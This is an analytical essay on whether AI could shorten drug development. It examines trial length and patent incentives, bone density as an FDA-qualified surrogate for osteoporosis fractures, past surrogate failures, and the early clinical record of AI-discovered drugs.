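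EML = p × [(ηδ)^c − (ηδ)^T] / (1 − ηδ)

Here EML is the "effective monopoly life", p is the chance that the drug succeeds, c is the number of years from invention to sale and T is the length of the patent. The discount factor δ gives each later year less weight, to allow for interest and for the chance that a better drug replaces this one. The factor η is below 1 if companies are more impatient than society.

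Suppose δ is 0.95 and ηδ is 0.90. Lengthening development from 8 years to 14 halves the protected period, from 12 years to 6. The value of that period to the company falls by more than half, 65 percent, because the remaining years also come later. The drug's value to society falls by only 26 percent, because patients keep benefiting after the patent expires.

The data fit this prediction. The number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent for each 10-point rise in survival, and the number of privately funded ones fell by about 13 percent. Of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years, essentially all were publicly funded. But the registry listed a sponsor for only about half of all trials, and the economists could not tell how much of the difference came from patents and how much from impatience.

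US law already makes up for some of the patent life lost during trials. Companies can recover half a year for each year in trials, up to five years, as long as the patent life left after approval does not exceed 14 years. Since 2010, many biological drugs have also had 12 years of protection from the date of approval, however long their trials took. Romosozumab and AGA2118 are antibodies, which belong to this group, so lost patent life probably explains less of the shortage of investment in osteoporosis drugs than it does in the cancer data.

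The estimate that each year saved raises investment by 7 to 23 percent comes from the same comparison of blood cancers and solid tumours. The economists call it a back-of-the-envelope figure. If it applied to osteoporosis, shortening trials by two years would increase the number of trials by about 14 to 51 percent. That would be a worthwhile gain, but it would still leave the nearly empty pipeline far from full. A large revival would also require much cheaper trials or better sales of new drugs.

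### Where the money would go

Teslo predicts that if AI improved drugs but trials stayed slow, money would flow to fields with quick results, "such as oncology". The cancer study supports only the narrower claim that, among cancers, research favours the sickest patients over early treatment and prevention. It doesn't show that cancer attracts money because its trials are quick. On average they aren't, since by Cho and colleagues' figures Phase III takes almost twice as long in cancer as in cardiovascular disease. Cancer drugs also had the lowest success rate of 14 disease areas in figures from the industry group BIO. High prices are a likelier reason for companies to keep investing in them.

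Diseases that need long trials could receive more money if AI raised the chance of success everywhere, because some long trials that lose money today would become worth running. Suppose a $750 million trial could lead to a drug worth $1.2 billion. At a 55 percent chance of success, the expected return is $660 million and a company should decline. At 84 percent, it is about $1 billion and the company should go ahead. But companies and investors have limited money, and the same improvement would make short trials more profitable too. They would probably fund short trials first, so diseases that need long ones would fall further behind even if they received more than they do now.

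An AI that was only better at predicting which drugs succeed would help osteoporosis less than most diseases, because osteoporosis drugs already pass Phase III so often. Osteoporosis would gain more from a drug so much better than the generics that insurers would pay for it and a trial could show the difference quickly. Prevention is the hardest case. When Budish and colleagues wrote, the FDA had approved six cancer-prevention products, and all of them had either relied on surrogate endpoints or received public funding for their trials. An AI-invented pill to prevent cancer in healthy 40-year-olds would probably need one or the other too.

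## Can early measurements replace long-term outcomes?

An early measurement can replace a long-term outcome if drugs that improve the measurement also improve the outcome. Researchers need many finished trials to check this. Teslo wants regulators to accept more of these surrogate endpoints. Her main example is bone density, which the FDA accepted for osteoporosis trials in December 2025 after a 12-year effort. The change could shrink the largest of these trials by more than 90 percent, but it would shorten them by much less.

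### How a surrogate shrinks a trial

Fracture trials are large because few women break a bone. In LOFT, Merck's trial of odanacatib, only 190 of 16,071 women broke a hip. In a bone-density trial, every woman scanned at the start and end adds evidence, so the trial can enroll far fewer women.

For a measurement like this, the number of patients needed in two equal groups combined is:

N = 42 × (s / D)²

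D is the difference between the two groups' average changes, and s is the standard deviation of the change among individual patients. The 42 is based on the same standards of reliability as the formula for counting events. If a drug raises hip density by 3 percentage points more than a placebo does, and s is 4 percentage points, 75 women are enough to show that the drug builds bone.

Regulators also need to know whether it prevents fractures. If only gains above 2 percent reliably prevent them, researchers have to show that the gain exceeds 2 percent, not just zero. This lowers D from 3 to 1, so the trial needs about 670 women, still only 4 percent of the number in LOFT.

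### Why a good predictor can be a poor surrogate

After a heart attack, patients who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die. In the 1980s, doctors hoped to prevent some of these deaths with drugs that suppress the extra beats. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a trial called CAST tested this by giving one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. Investigators stopped the trial after a mean of 10 months because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, the kind doctors had hoped to prevent, were 3.6 times as common.

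The drugs did suppress the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes, so researchers who counted only those beats would have judged the drugs a success. In 1992, a follow-up trial of a third drug, ethmozine, ended early because deaths rose again.

Bone density has misled researchers too. It predicts fractures well in untreated people. FNIH's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* (2016), a filing to the FDA from the foundation that supports the US National Institutes of Health, cites a study of 9,704 American women. The quarter of women with the lowest hip density broke a hip about ten times as often as the quarter with the highest. But fluoride raised bone density without preventing fractures, as Teslo recounts in her case study for the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* series. It changes the mineral in bone, making it denser but more brittle. After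 that failure, the FDA began to insist on fracture trials.

The easier test for a surrogate is whether patients with a worse measurement have worse outcomes, and heartbeats and bone density both passed it. The harder test is whether changing the measurement with a drug changes the outcome. A single trial can answer the first question, but *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* explains that only a comparison of several trials can answer the second. Agencies that decide whether health systems should pay for a drug reason similarly. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement*, they rank biological plausibility as the weakest evidence for a surrogate, correlation among individuals as stronger, and agreement between treatment effects across randomised trials as the strongest.

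### Pooling the osteoporosis trials

In 2013, Mary Bouxsein of Harvard and an international group of academics set out to apply the harder test to bone density. Their project, SABRE, eventually gathered the individual records of more than 160,000 people from 52 trials, according to *Advancing a new regulatory pathway for conduct of osteoporosis clinical trials*, the project's page at BIDMC, the Boston hospital where Bouxsein works.

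The researchers plotted each trial as one point on a graph, with how much more hip density rose on the drug than on placebo on the horizontal axis and how much the drug reduced fractures on the vertical axis. They then fit a line through the points. r² is the share of the variation in fracture reduction that the line accounts for, so 1 would mean that the difference in density predicts the drug's effect on fractures perfectly, and 0 would mean that it doesn't predict the effect at all.

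In *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024) used data from 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. They converted readings from three makes of scanner to a common scale and, where they could, used the same fracture definitions across trials.

| Fracture | r² after 12 months | r² after 24 months (95% interval) | Density gain needed at 24 months |
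|---|---|---|---|
| Spine, on X-ray | 0.59 | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) | 1.43% |
| Hip | 0.27 | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.65) | 3.07% |
| Any bone outside the spine | 0.27 | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.72) | 2.13% |
| All except spine fractures seen only on X-ray | 0.46 | 0.71 (0.32 to 0.83) | 2.04% |

The last column shows the surrogate threshold effect. The researchers draw a band around the fitted line that should contain 95 percent of future trials. The threshold is the smallest density gain at which the whole band corresponds to fewer fractures. A new drug that raises hip density by 2.5 percent more than placebo would therefore probably prevent spine fractures, but its effect on hip fractures would remain uncertain.

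Researchers often treat an r² above 0.65 as strong. According to *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, a German assessment institute requires a correlation of at least 0.85, equivalent to an r² of about 0.72, and considers a correlation of 0.7 or below, equivalent to an r² of 0.49 or below, weak. The surrogate's r² for spine fractures just passes both thresholds, but its r² for hip fractures falls in the weak range. Teslo's case study attributes this to the rarity of hip fractures, which makes each trial's estimate imprecise. That is plausible, but it also means that the evidence is weakest for the most dangerous kind of fracture. In the surrogate's defence, Teslo adds that diastolic blood pressure, which regulators have long accepted as a surrogate for stroke, has an r² of only 0.58.

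The intervals are wide despite the large number of participants because each trial counts as one point, and only 14 or 15 trials measured density at 24 months and recorded enough fractures. Adding patients to those trials would make each point more precise but would not add more points.

In *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) checked how well the thresholds would work in small trials. They drew patients at random from 11 large trials to create a thousand simulated trials of each size, then compared the predictions from bone density with the actual fracture results. The agreement levelled off at about 500 patients. Above that size, in 9 of the 11 trials, at least 90 percent of the simulated versions gave the right answer about spine fractures. This is encouraging, but the simulated trials reuse data from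 the project that produced the thresholds, so they don't show how well the method would work for a new kind of drug.

### What the FDA accepted

On 19 December 2025, the FDA (2025) qualified the percentage change in total hip bone density over 24 months as a surrogate endpoint for Phase III trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis. Any company can now use it for that purpose without justifying it again. It was the first surrogate endpoint to qualify through the agency's biomarker programme, according to a statement on Business Wire.

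FNIH originally proposed in its filing that sponsors would still have to show in a trial that their drug reduced spine fractures, and would have to confirm its other benefits after approval. The FDA's announcement includes neither condition.

The table compares LOFT with a typical density trial and the one Entera Bio plans for EB613, its osteoporosis tablet. The range of 500 to 1,200 women comes from experts Teslo consulted for the Institute for Progress.

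| | LOFT | Typical density trial | EB613 trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 16,071 | 500 to 1,200 | About 750 |
| Time each woman is followed | 3 years (median) | 2 years | 1 year |
| Patient-years | 48,000 | 1,000 to 2,400 | 750 |

Measuring bone density instead of fractures reduces the patient-years a trial needs by at least 95 percent, but it reduces the trial's length by less. The FDA says fracture trials take two to five years, and each woman in a density trial still needs two years between scans. Teslo's case study gives an estimate of less than 18 months, which is too short for the 24-month measurement the FDA qualified.

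Even with a one-year measurement, Entera's planned trial would take about two years, twice Amodei's figure for a drug's whole path. In July 2025, before the qualification, the company announced that the FDA had agreed to a 24-month registrational trial, meaning one intended to support approval, with hip density as the main outcome (Entera Bio, 2025). In March 2026, it asked to use density at 12 months instead, which it expected to bring the results forward by about a year. Entera Bio (2026) reported that the FDA accepted the new plan in June. The company expected to start the trial in late 2026 and have results in the second half of 2028.

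The FDA's qualification does not cover the 12-month measurement, which also predicts fractures less well. But EB613 is a special case because its active ingredient, teriparatide, has been sold as an injection since 2002. Entera mainly has to show that the tablet does what the injection does, and can use the injection's safety record. A company with a new molecule might not get the same terms.

A new molecule would also need a larger trial to test its safety. If half of 750 women took the drug, that would be 375 people, a quarter of the 1,500 that the ICH E1 guideline calls for. Safety testing, rather than proof of benefit, would therefore now determine the size of the programme for a new osteoporosis drug. Even 1,500 people would be too few to reveal an increase in strokes like the one seen with odanacatib.

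Bone density is also least reliable as a surrogate for drugs that work in new ways. In *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) found much the same relationship between density and fractures after removing every drug that did not slow bone breakdown in the usual way. This was a weak test, because the 24-month data included only two such drugs, teriparatide and odanacatib. With 12-month data they could also include romosozumab, which raised hip density by about 6 percent and still fell within the expected range. Kawaguchi warns that a drug with a new mechanism may need further evidence. Amodei hopes AI will invent new kinds of treatment for many diseases. If one of them strengthened bone in an untried way, regulators would have good reason to be cautious, because fluoride raised bone density without reducing fractures.

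### Was science the obstacle?

Teslo blames the 12 years on scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process, not on a lack of scientific ability. The history of SABRE largely supports her, because the method existed well before the project began. Doctors had used bone density since the 1980s, and FNIH's filing mentions two analyses, published more than ten years before the filing, that compared density gains with fracture reductions across trials.

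Collecting the data took until 2018. Three of SABRE's leaders told Teslo that this was the most time-consuming part. Many datasets had changed hands when companies merged or licensed their drugs, so the team had to track down the owners and negotiate with each one. Most companies were willing to share, but the legal work was slow.

The project had about $2 million over more than a decade, or 0.4 percent of the cost of one $500 million fracture trial. The academics worked on it alongside teaching and their other research, and at one point accepted money from the National Dairy Council. One of them, Dennis Black, said that more staff to handle the data would have saved time. Drug companies provided most of the money. Teslo describes the government's share as very small, but grant records suggest it was larger than that. NIH RePORTER lists two FDA grants, $225,766 in 2022 for *Regulatory qualification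 for DXA bone mineral density as a surrogate endpoint* and $250,000 for *Planning for biomarker qualification, implementation and dissemination for BMD*. If both grants are part of the $2 million, they make up almost a quarter of it.

The regulatory process overlapped with most of the project. Teslo's case study says that qualification took nine years, but also that the team sent its first formal letter in 2018, which would make it seven. FNIH's filing mentions a letter of intent in 2016, so nine seems right. The FDA accepted the team's detailed plan in 2022. In March 2024, it promised a decision within ten months, according to ASBMR (2024), the bone researchers' society that helped fund the project. The decision took 21 months.

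Other markers also support Teslo's point about incentives. She found five surrogate endpoints moving through the programme, two of which had private sponsors. Both measured liver stiffness, and each sponsor owned the measuring technology and so could profit from its acceptance. Nobody owns bone density, so a company that pays to validate it also helps its competitors. Two cases are too few to prove her explanation, but they are consistent with it.

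There were also scientific difficulties. After its experience with fluoride, the FDA had good reason to ask for strong evidence, and the evidence on hip fractures is still not conclusive. Teslo says that all the data already existed, but some of the trials in the final database, including those of romosozumab, finished after 2013. These trials helped show that the relationship holds for drugs that build bone as well as those that slow its loss.

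Bone density was also an unusually easy case, because nearly every osteoporosis trial had measured it and many of the drugs had worked. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) reports that only 8 of the 61 biomarkers of all kinds that had entered the programme by July 2025 had qualified, and that about half had not got past the first stage. It attributes this to both the scientific complexity of the task and the programme's design. Drug company employees helped write the paper and would benefit from an easier process, so its admission that the science is hard is more credible. For a new marker, researchers may first have to run the trials that would validate it, and Teslo herself thinks this could take several decades under the current system.

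### Approval before the proof

The FDA also approves drugs based on unvalidated markers. Under accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real. If that trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Since 2022, the agency has been able to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

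When an early marker correctly predicts that a drug will help, patients get the drug sooner. Lung cancer patients, for example, could take osimertinib 16 months before its regular approval. But even the larger trial behind that approval used a surrogate for how long patients live.

Bevacizumab shows the risk of relying on an early measurement that does not predict survival. The FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in February 2008, after a trial in which it delayed tumour growth by about five and a half months. In later trials, the delay was only about one to three months, and patients did not live longer. The drug can cause serious bleeding and high blood pressure, and the FDA withdrew the breast cancer approval in November 2011, after patients had been using the drug for more than three and a half years.

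The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab caused a larger dispute. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen stopped both its Phase III trials early because they seemed certain to fail. A later analysis found that patients on the high dose declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In June 2021, the FDA approved the drug against the advice of its outside experts, because it removed amyloid. Biogen abandoned it in 2024, before the trial meant to confirm its benefit had finished.

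Another drug that removes amyloid, lecanemab, did pass its confirmatory trial, which followed 1,795 patients for 18 months. Those on the drug declined 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale than those on placebo, or 27 percent less. The FDA converted the approval to a regular one in July 2023. Doctors still disagree about whether patients or their families would notice the difference. So removing amyloid probably does slow the disease, but researchers can infer little from it about whether a patient will benefit enough to justify the risks, which include swelling and bleeding in the brain.

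These cases have made surrogates controversial. According to the overview of *Proxy Praxis*, prominent figures in cancer research worry about relying on them too much, while many researchers who study ageing hope to find new ones.

### What AI can add

Teslo expects AI to help by finding promising markers, analysing data from many trials and modelling how a marker causes an outcome. AI has begun to improve how researchers measure existing markers. In March 2025, the European Medicines Agency accepted AIM-NASH, an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials for a severe form of fatty liver disease, and the FDA did the same that December. Pathologists often disagree about the same biopsy, and more consistent scores reduce s in the formula above, so a trial needs fewer patients. But more consistent scores don't establish that patients whose biopsies improve will avoid liver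 failure.

AI could also look for new markers in old data. Sponsors of osteoporosis trials have taken X-rays and density scans of tens of thousands of women and recorded their later fractures. A model might find a pattern in those images that predicts a drug's effect on hip fractures better than density does, and researchers could test that pattern across the same trials without enrolling anyone new. They could not do this for most of the newer measurements Kawaguchi describes, such as the water content of bone on an MRI scan, unless the old trials included them.

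The small number of trials limits this approach. With 14 trials, a marker unrelated to fractures would reach an r² of 0.65 by chance about once in 2,000 attempts. An r² that high is therefore strong evidence for a single marker chosen in advance, such as bone density. But an AI that tried 10,000 patterns would find about five useless ones that looked just as good. More computing power would make this problem worse, and only further trials could show which patterns were real.

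AI could have saved SABRE some work on matching definitions and converting scanner readings. It would have helped less with the companies' lawyers, and the FDA would still have had to decide how much uncertainty about hip fractures to accept.

### The hardest case is ageing

Teslo calls ageing the most extreme example of a slow outcome and writes that a trial would have to follow large numbers of people "for decades". How long it would take depends on their age at the start. By the formula for counting events, a trial needs about 840 deaths to detect a 20 percent reduction in the death rate. In rich countries, roughly 2 percent of people aged 70 die within a year, compared with 0.2 percent of those aged 40, and the rate doubles about every eight years. A trial with 10,000 people would take about four years to record enough deaths if they were 70 at the start, not much longer than LOFT, and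 about 19 years if they were 40.

Both figures are optimistic because volunteers tend to be healthier than average and a drug that slows ageing might take years to affect the death rate. Still, Teslo's figure of "decades" applies mainly to treating people in middle age, when such a drug might do the most good.

Funding is an obstacle even for the shorter kind of trial. In the mid-2010s, researchers proposed TAME, a trial that would give the diabetes drug metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and follow them for six years. It would count deaths and several diseases of old age together, so that it recorded enough events. The organisers then spent years looking for funding, partly because metformin is a cheap generic and no company would profit if the trial succeeded.

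The best-known candidates for a surrogate are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA. Some predict death better than actual age does, so they pass the easier test, but there is little evidence that they pass the harder one. Different clocks can also disagree. In CALERIE, a trial in which about 220 healthy adults tried to eat 25 percent less for two years, one clock indicated that they were ageing 2 to 3 percent more slowly, while others showed no clear change. Nobody knows which was right, because the trial was far too small and short to measure how long people lived. No ageing marker had qualified through the FDA's surrogate programme by the end of 2025. The first surrogate of any kind to qualify was bone density.

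Researchers validated bone density as a substitute for fractures using more than a dozen large trials, most of them of drugs that prevented fractures. No drug has yet been shown to slow ageing in people, so no comparable set of trials exists for ageing. Trials of drugs that prolong life in other ways, such as statins, could provide a partial substitute if their sponsors kept blood samples. But if an ageing clock responded to statins, the change might reflect healthier arteries rather than slower ageing. The first drug against ageing will therefore probably need a long trial that counts diseases and deaths, and that trial would provide only the first of the results needed to validate a clock.

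## Can AI predict what a drug will do in people?

AI can already help chemists design molecules that people tolerate. No one has yet shown that it can predict which molecules will make patients better, because few of the drugs it helped design have finished the necessary trials. Teslo argues that AI won't get good at such predictions without far more data from human bodies. Her argument fits today's systems well but is less conclusive for the much more capable AI that Amodei has in mind, although her critics underestimate how hard it would be for even that AI to make good predictions without those data.

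### The feedback loop

Teslo argues that AI can't predict with near certainty which drugs will work using the data it has now. She concedes that if it could, a Phase III trial might become a formality. Developers train most of their drug models on results from animals and from cells in dishes, which are imperfect guides to people. To predict much better, a model would need detailed measurements from many people.

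She thinks those measurements have to come from learning trials. These are small, early trials that sponsors run to find out how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds, whereas validation trials, usually Phase III, are meant to confirm that a drug works and is safe. A learning trial can therefore be useful even when the drug fails. Researchers can use the results to improve the AI model and the model to find a better drug, but they need another trial to check whether that drug is better, so they can't repeat the cycle any faster than they can run trials.

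Signs that a drug helps patients usually appear only in Phase II, where the median trial takes almost two years. Even if an AI could redesign the drug overnight, researchers would still have to wait about two years to see whether the new version helps patients.

The shortage of data is as serious a problem as the delay. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories and stored in one public database. Chancellor's ten years of industry data covered only about 11,000 programmes. Many of those ended for commercial reasons, so their outcomes are not evidence about biology, and companies keep much of the detailed data private. Transformer, an online publication about AI, pointed out in August 2026 that cancer researchers have no database comparable to the one for proteins.

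Teslo overstates the case when she writes that the data AI needs "can only come from trials in people". Some people are born with a gene variant that weakens the protein a drug is meant to block, and their medical records show the effects of partly blocking it for life. Drugs with this kind of genetic support are two to three times as likely to succeed, according to The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by an investor in early-stage biotechnology companies. Scans, biopsies and tissue from operations also provide human data. But none of these sources can show what a new chemical will do to the liver, or whether blocking the protein at 60 helps as much as having a weakened form from birth.

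Her loop also covers how long each round takes but not how much researchers learn from it. A thousand learning trials run at once would produce a thousand results in the same two years, so more trials would improve the models even if none became faster, provided hospitals could find the patients.

### Better tests or more candidates?

Jack Scannell, who described Eroom's law, has a related explanation for why drugs keep getting more expensive even though chemists can now make and screen molecules far more cheaply. In 2016, he and Jim Bosley argued that the number of candidates matters much less than predictive validity, which is how closely results in a test model, such as a mouse or a dish of cells, match results in patients. They calculated that raising the correlation between model and patient results by 0.1 can help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

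A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the true benefit of the candidates and their scores in the laboratory both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r. A company screens n candidates and develops the one with the highest score. On average, the true benefit of that candidate is:

B = r × M(n)

B is measured in standard deviations above the average candidate. M(n) is the expected highest score among n candidates, and it grows slowly, from 3.24 for a thousand to 4.86 for a million.

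| Correlation with results in patients | Best of 1,000 candidates | Best of 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Improving a weak test from r = 0.3 to r = 0.5 helps a company more than screening a thousand times as many candidates. When the test is poor, the molecule that scores highest out of a million does so largely because it happens to suit the test.

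Generative AI can propose millions of molecules at almost no cost, which increases n. By Scannell's reasoning, this will do little for patients unless AI also raises r. The Century of Biology quotes his standing joke about excited announcements of AI in medicine, that drugs must cost more than in 1950 because computers have slowed down.

Scannell also argues that good test models become redundant once companies have used them to find drugs. Tests in infected mice predicted well which antibiotics would cure people, so companies found those antibiotics. The diseases that still lack good treatments are mostly those with misleading models, such as Alzheimer's. Osteoporosis fits this pattern, since the drugs that companies found using the rat model are now generics that new drugs have to beat.

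*AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by an investor, accepts that the cost of trials is the main cause of the trend but argues that better discovery will still be profitable. By its figures, work before human testing accounts for only 7 percent of total spending on a typical drug, but about 30 percent of spending up to the end of Phase II. Small companies often sell their drugs around that point, so cheaper discovery could make these companies much more profitable while barely changing the overall cost of a new medicine. That is a good argument for investing in them, but cheaper discovery doesn't reduce the cost or length of the trials that come afterwards.

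### The record of AI-designed drugs

The term "AI-designed drug" has no agreed definition. Chemists have used software for decades, and the FDA does not record whether a company used AI to discover a drug. BiopharmaTrend's *Beyond Legacy Tools* proposes a strict definition that would exclude the vast majority of self-described AI drug developers. According to The Century of Biology, the investor Simon Barnett finds the idea of an "AI drug" annoying.

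The most widely cited success rates come from a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis. Deloitte's *The convergence of AI technologies and human expertise in pharma R&D* gives the Phase I sample as 24 molecules that had completed the phase by December 2023. Only ten had completed Phase II. The table compares the AI success rates with Chancellor's rates for the industry and adds a 95 percent confidence interval for each AI figure.

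| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | 95% interval | All programmes (Chancellor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68 to 97% | 47.3% |
| II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12 to 74% | 28.0% |

The Phase I result is probably not luck. But Phase I mainly tests safety, and a model can learn about safety from chemists' large libraries of compounds with known side effects. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because Chancellor's count of failures includes tolerable drugs that companies dropped for showing too little benefit. A start-up whose value depends on one or two drugs has less reason to drop one on those grounds.

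Phase II is the better test of whether AI can predict a drug's effect on disease, but the evidence there is too limited to show an advantage. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 28 percent chance of success, would produce four or more successes about 30 percent of the time. If the AI success rates in the table were exact, and AI-discovered drugs did as well as other drugs in Phase III and at approval, about 18 percent of those entering trials would win approval, compared with 6.7 percent in Chancellor's data. If the Phase II rate were instead at the bottom of its interval, about 5 percent would.

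More recent counts have not settled the question. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), from a company that sells AI software to drugmakers, cites an analysis presented at a cancer conference that year, which counted 117 "AI-enabled" products in human trials. Of these, 60 had completed Phase I and only 8 had completed Phase II. That is fewer than the ten Boston Consulting Group had counted more than two years earlier, presumably because the two teams defined an AI drug differently. Other trackers list more than 173 programmes.

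Some drugs developed with AI have failed for ordinary reasons. Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, cut its programmes from 11 to seven in May 2025, according to GEN's *Trends for 2026*. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) describes the cuts as a way to save money after a merger, but one of the dropped drugs, REC-994, had also disappointed in patients. Recursion had found it by using software to compare images of diseased and healthy cells. In a Phase II trial of patients with malformed blood vessels in the brain, early scans looked promising, but longer follow-up did not confirm the improvement. The software company Schrödinger halted its leukaemia drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after the treatment killed two patients, IntuitionLabs reports.

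No AI-discovered drug had won FDA approval when Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* appeared in July 2026, and Transformer reported in August that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market anywhere. This is weaker evidence against AI than it seems, because the median time from first dose to approval is ten years. A drug designed by a modern AI system in 2023 would normally still be years from the end of its trials.

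### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Rentosertib comes closest to being an AI drug, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. The company wanted to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs and most patients die within a few years of diagnosis. Its software searched biological data and scientific papers and picked a protein called TNIK, which few researchers had linked to the disease. A second program designed molecules to block TNIK. Insilico had a candidate ready for safety testing about 18 months after choosing the target.

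The Phase IIa trial, published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial was mainly a test of safety, but the investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. This normally declines as the disease progresses.

| Group | Patients | Average change in lung capacity | 95% interval |
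|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 ml |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml |

The gap of 119 ml is large compared with that of nerandomilast, the newest drug for the disease, which won US approval in 2025 with a gap of about 69 ml after a year. But the rentosertib groups were tiny, and a rough calculation from the two intervals puts the true difference between about zero and 250 ml. Some patients stopped taking rentosertib because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The investigators called for larger and longer trials. According to a passage from the paper quoted by IntuitionLabs, AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II at similar rates to others.

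A trial with about 115 patients would be enough to confirm the benefit if it is as large as it looked, or about 450 if it is half as large. Neither number is a serious obstacle for Insilico, which set out to raise about $260 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in December 2025. But the main trial of nerandomilast enrolled 1,177 people and followed them for a year, so Insilico's drug, which took AI 18 months to design, will probably spend longer than that in Phase III alone. The drug had already taken three years to get from the first human dose to the first Phase IIa results.

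Zasocitinib, a tablet for psoriasis, is closer to the market. It blocks TYK2, a protein that immune cells use to pass on signals. The biotechnology company Nimbus designed it with Schrödinger's software, which simulates the physics of how a molecule fits its target and uses machine learning to search through more molecules than it could simulate. Takeda later bought the drug. In a Phase IIb trial with 259 patients, about two-thirds of those on the two highest doses had at least a 75 percent improvement in their skin after 12 weeks, compared with 6 percent on placebo. In December 2025, Takeda announced that zasocitinib had succeeded in two Phase III trials with about 1,800 patients in total, and said it would apply for approval.

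Schrödinger's software helped chemists find a molecule that blocks TYK2 without affecting related proteins. This is impressive chemistry, but it isn't evidence that AI can predict which treatments will work in people, because another company's drug, deucravacitinib, had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps psoriasis. Takeda's trials also show that even a large effect can do little to shorten Phase III. Doctors could see the main result after 16 weeks of treatment, but the company announced it about two years after the trials began.

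### Could powerful AI do without the data?

These results would not trouble the reader who objected in the comments at Asimov Press that Amodei means a far more capable AI. The reader argues that such an AI would, by definition, need no more data than human researchers do to design a drug. It might also collect data from accurate simulations, or from organs grown in the laboratory for each patient. If it could cure a disease in a system that gives results 100 times faster than a trial, with 99 percent certainty that the cure would also work in people, one short trial might be enough.

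The point about data is weaker than it sounds, because even the best human researchers, using all the data they have, see about nine in ten of their drugs fail in trials. An AI that only matched them would fail as often. To do much better, it would have to find patterns in existing data that people have missed, or collect better data.

It would also be hard to establish that a simulation is right 99 percent of the time. To be 95 percent sure that it is at least that accurate, researchers would have to check about 300 of its predictions against results in people and find no mistakes. Old trials could supply some of these checks, but the training data of an AI trained on the medical literature may already include their results. A fair test has to use trials that have not finished, so researchers would have to wait for the results. A much less reliable simulation could still be very valuable.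 If it were correct for half the drugs it recommended, the success rate from first dose to approval would rise about fivefold.

Another commenter thought that the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann would have been no better at finding drugs than an average pharmaceutical scientist today. The first reader replied that von Neumann helped to invent the computer, which has since contributed to many drugs. Both points are reasonable, but the second supports Amodei less than it appears to, because computers took decades to change medicine and his forecast allows five to ten years.

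Amodei accepts that a lack of data can limit what intelligence achieves. He compares biologists with particle physicists, who have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. He thinks a superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by building a bigger accelerator sooner. In biology, he expects AI to develop new instruments and experiments that would supply the missing data. His argument therefore doesn't require a model to work everything out from existing papers.

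The most ambitious of these tools would be a virtual cell, a computer model that predicts how a living cell responds when something in it changes. Biologists were far from building one when Asimov Press published *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei's essay. They could not reliably predict whether a plant gene would produce a working protein in *E. coli*, the bacterium they have studied most. When scientists deleted Akt1, an important gene, in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal. McCarty argues that no amount of computation can produce a virtual cell without faster experiments and measurements that follow cells over time.

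Results since then have been mixed. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested several deep-learning models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers switch genes on or off. None beat very simple methods, such as adding together the effects of two separate changes. The same year, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that its State model did beat simple methods after training on data from more than 100 million cells that scientists had altered. The State result supports McCarty's view that progress depends on experiments, but it also shows that laboratories can produce some kinds of data in large quantities without waiting for patients.

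Organ chips are closer to practical use. They are small devices in which human cells grow in channels with fluid flowing past them, roughly as blood does. In 2022, scientists at Emulate tested the company's liver chip on 27 drugs whose effects on people were already known. The chip detected 87 percent of the drugs that had harmed patients' livers, many of which had passed animal tests, and flagged none of the safe ones. The sample was small and Emulate sells the chip, but liver damage is a common reason to abandon a drug, and results arrive in days or weeks. In Scannell's terms, the chip increases r for one kind of harm. No chip can yet show whether a drug prevents a stroke five years later, because that depends on the heart, the blood vessels, the brain and the patient's habits.

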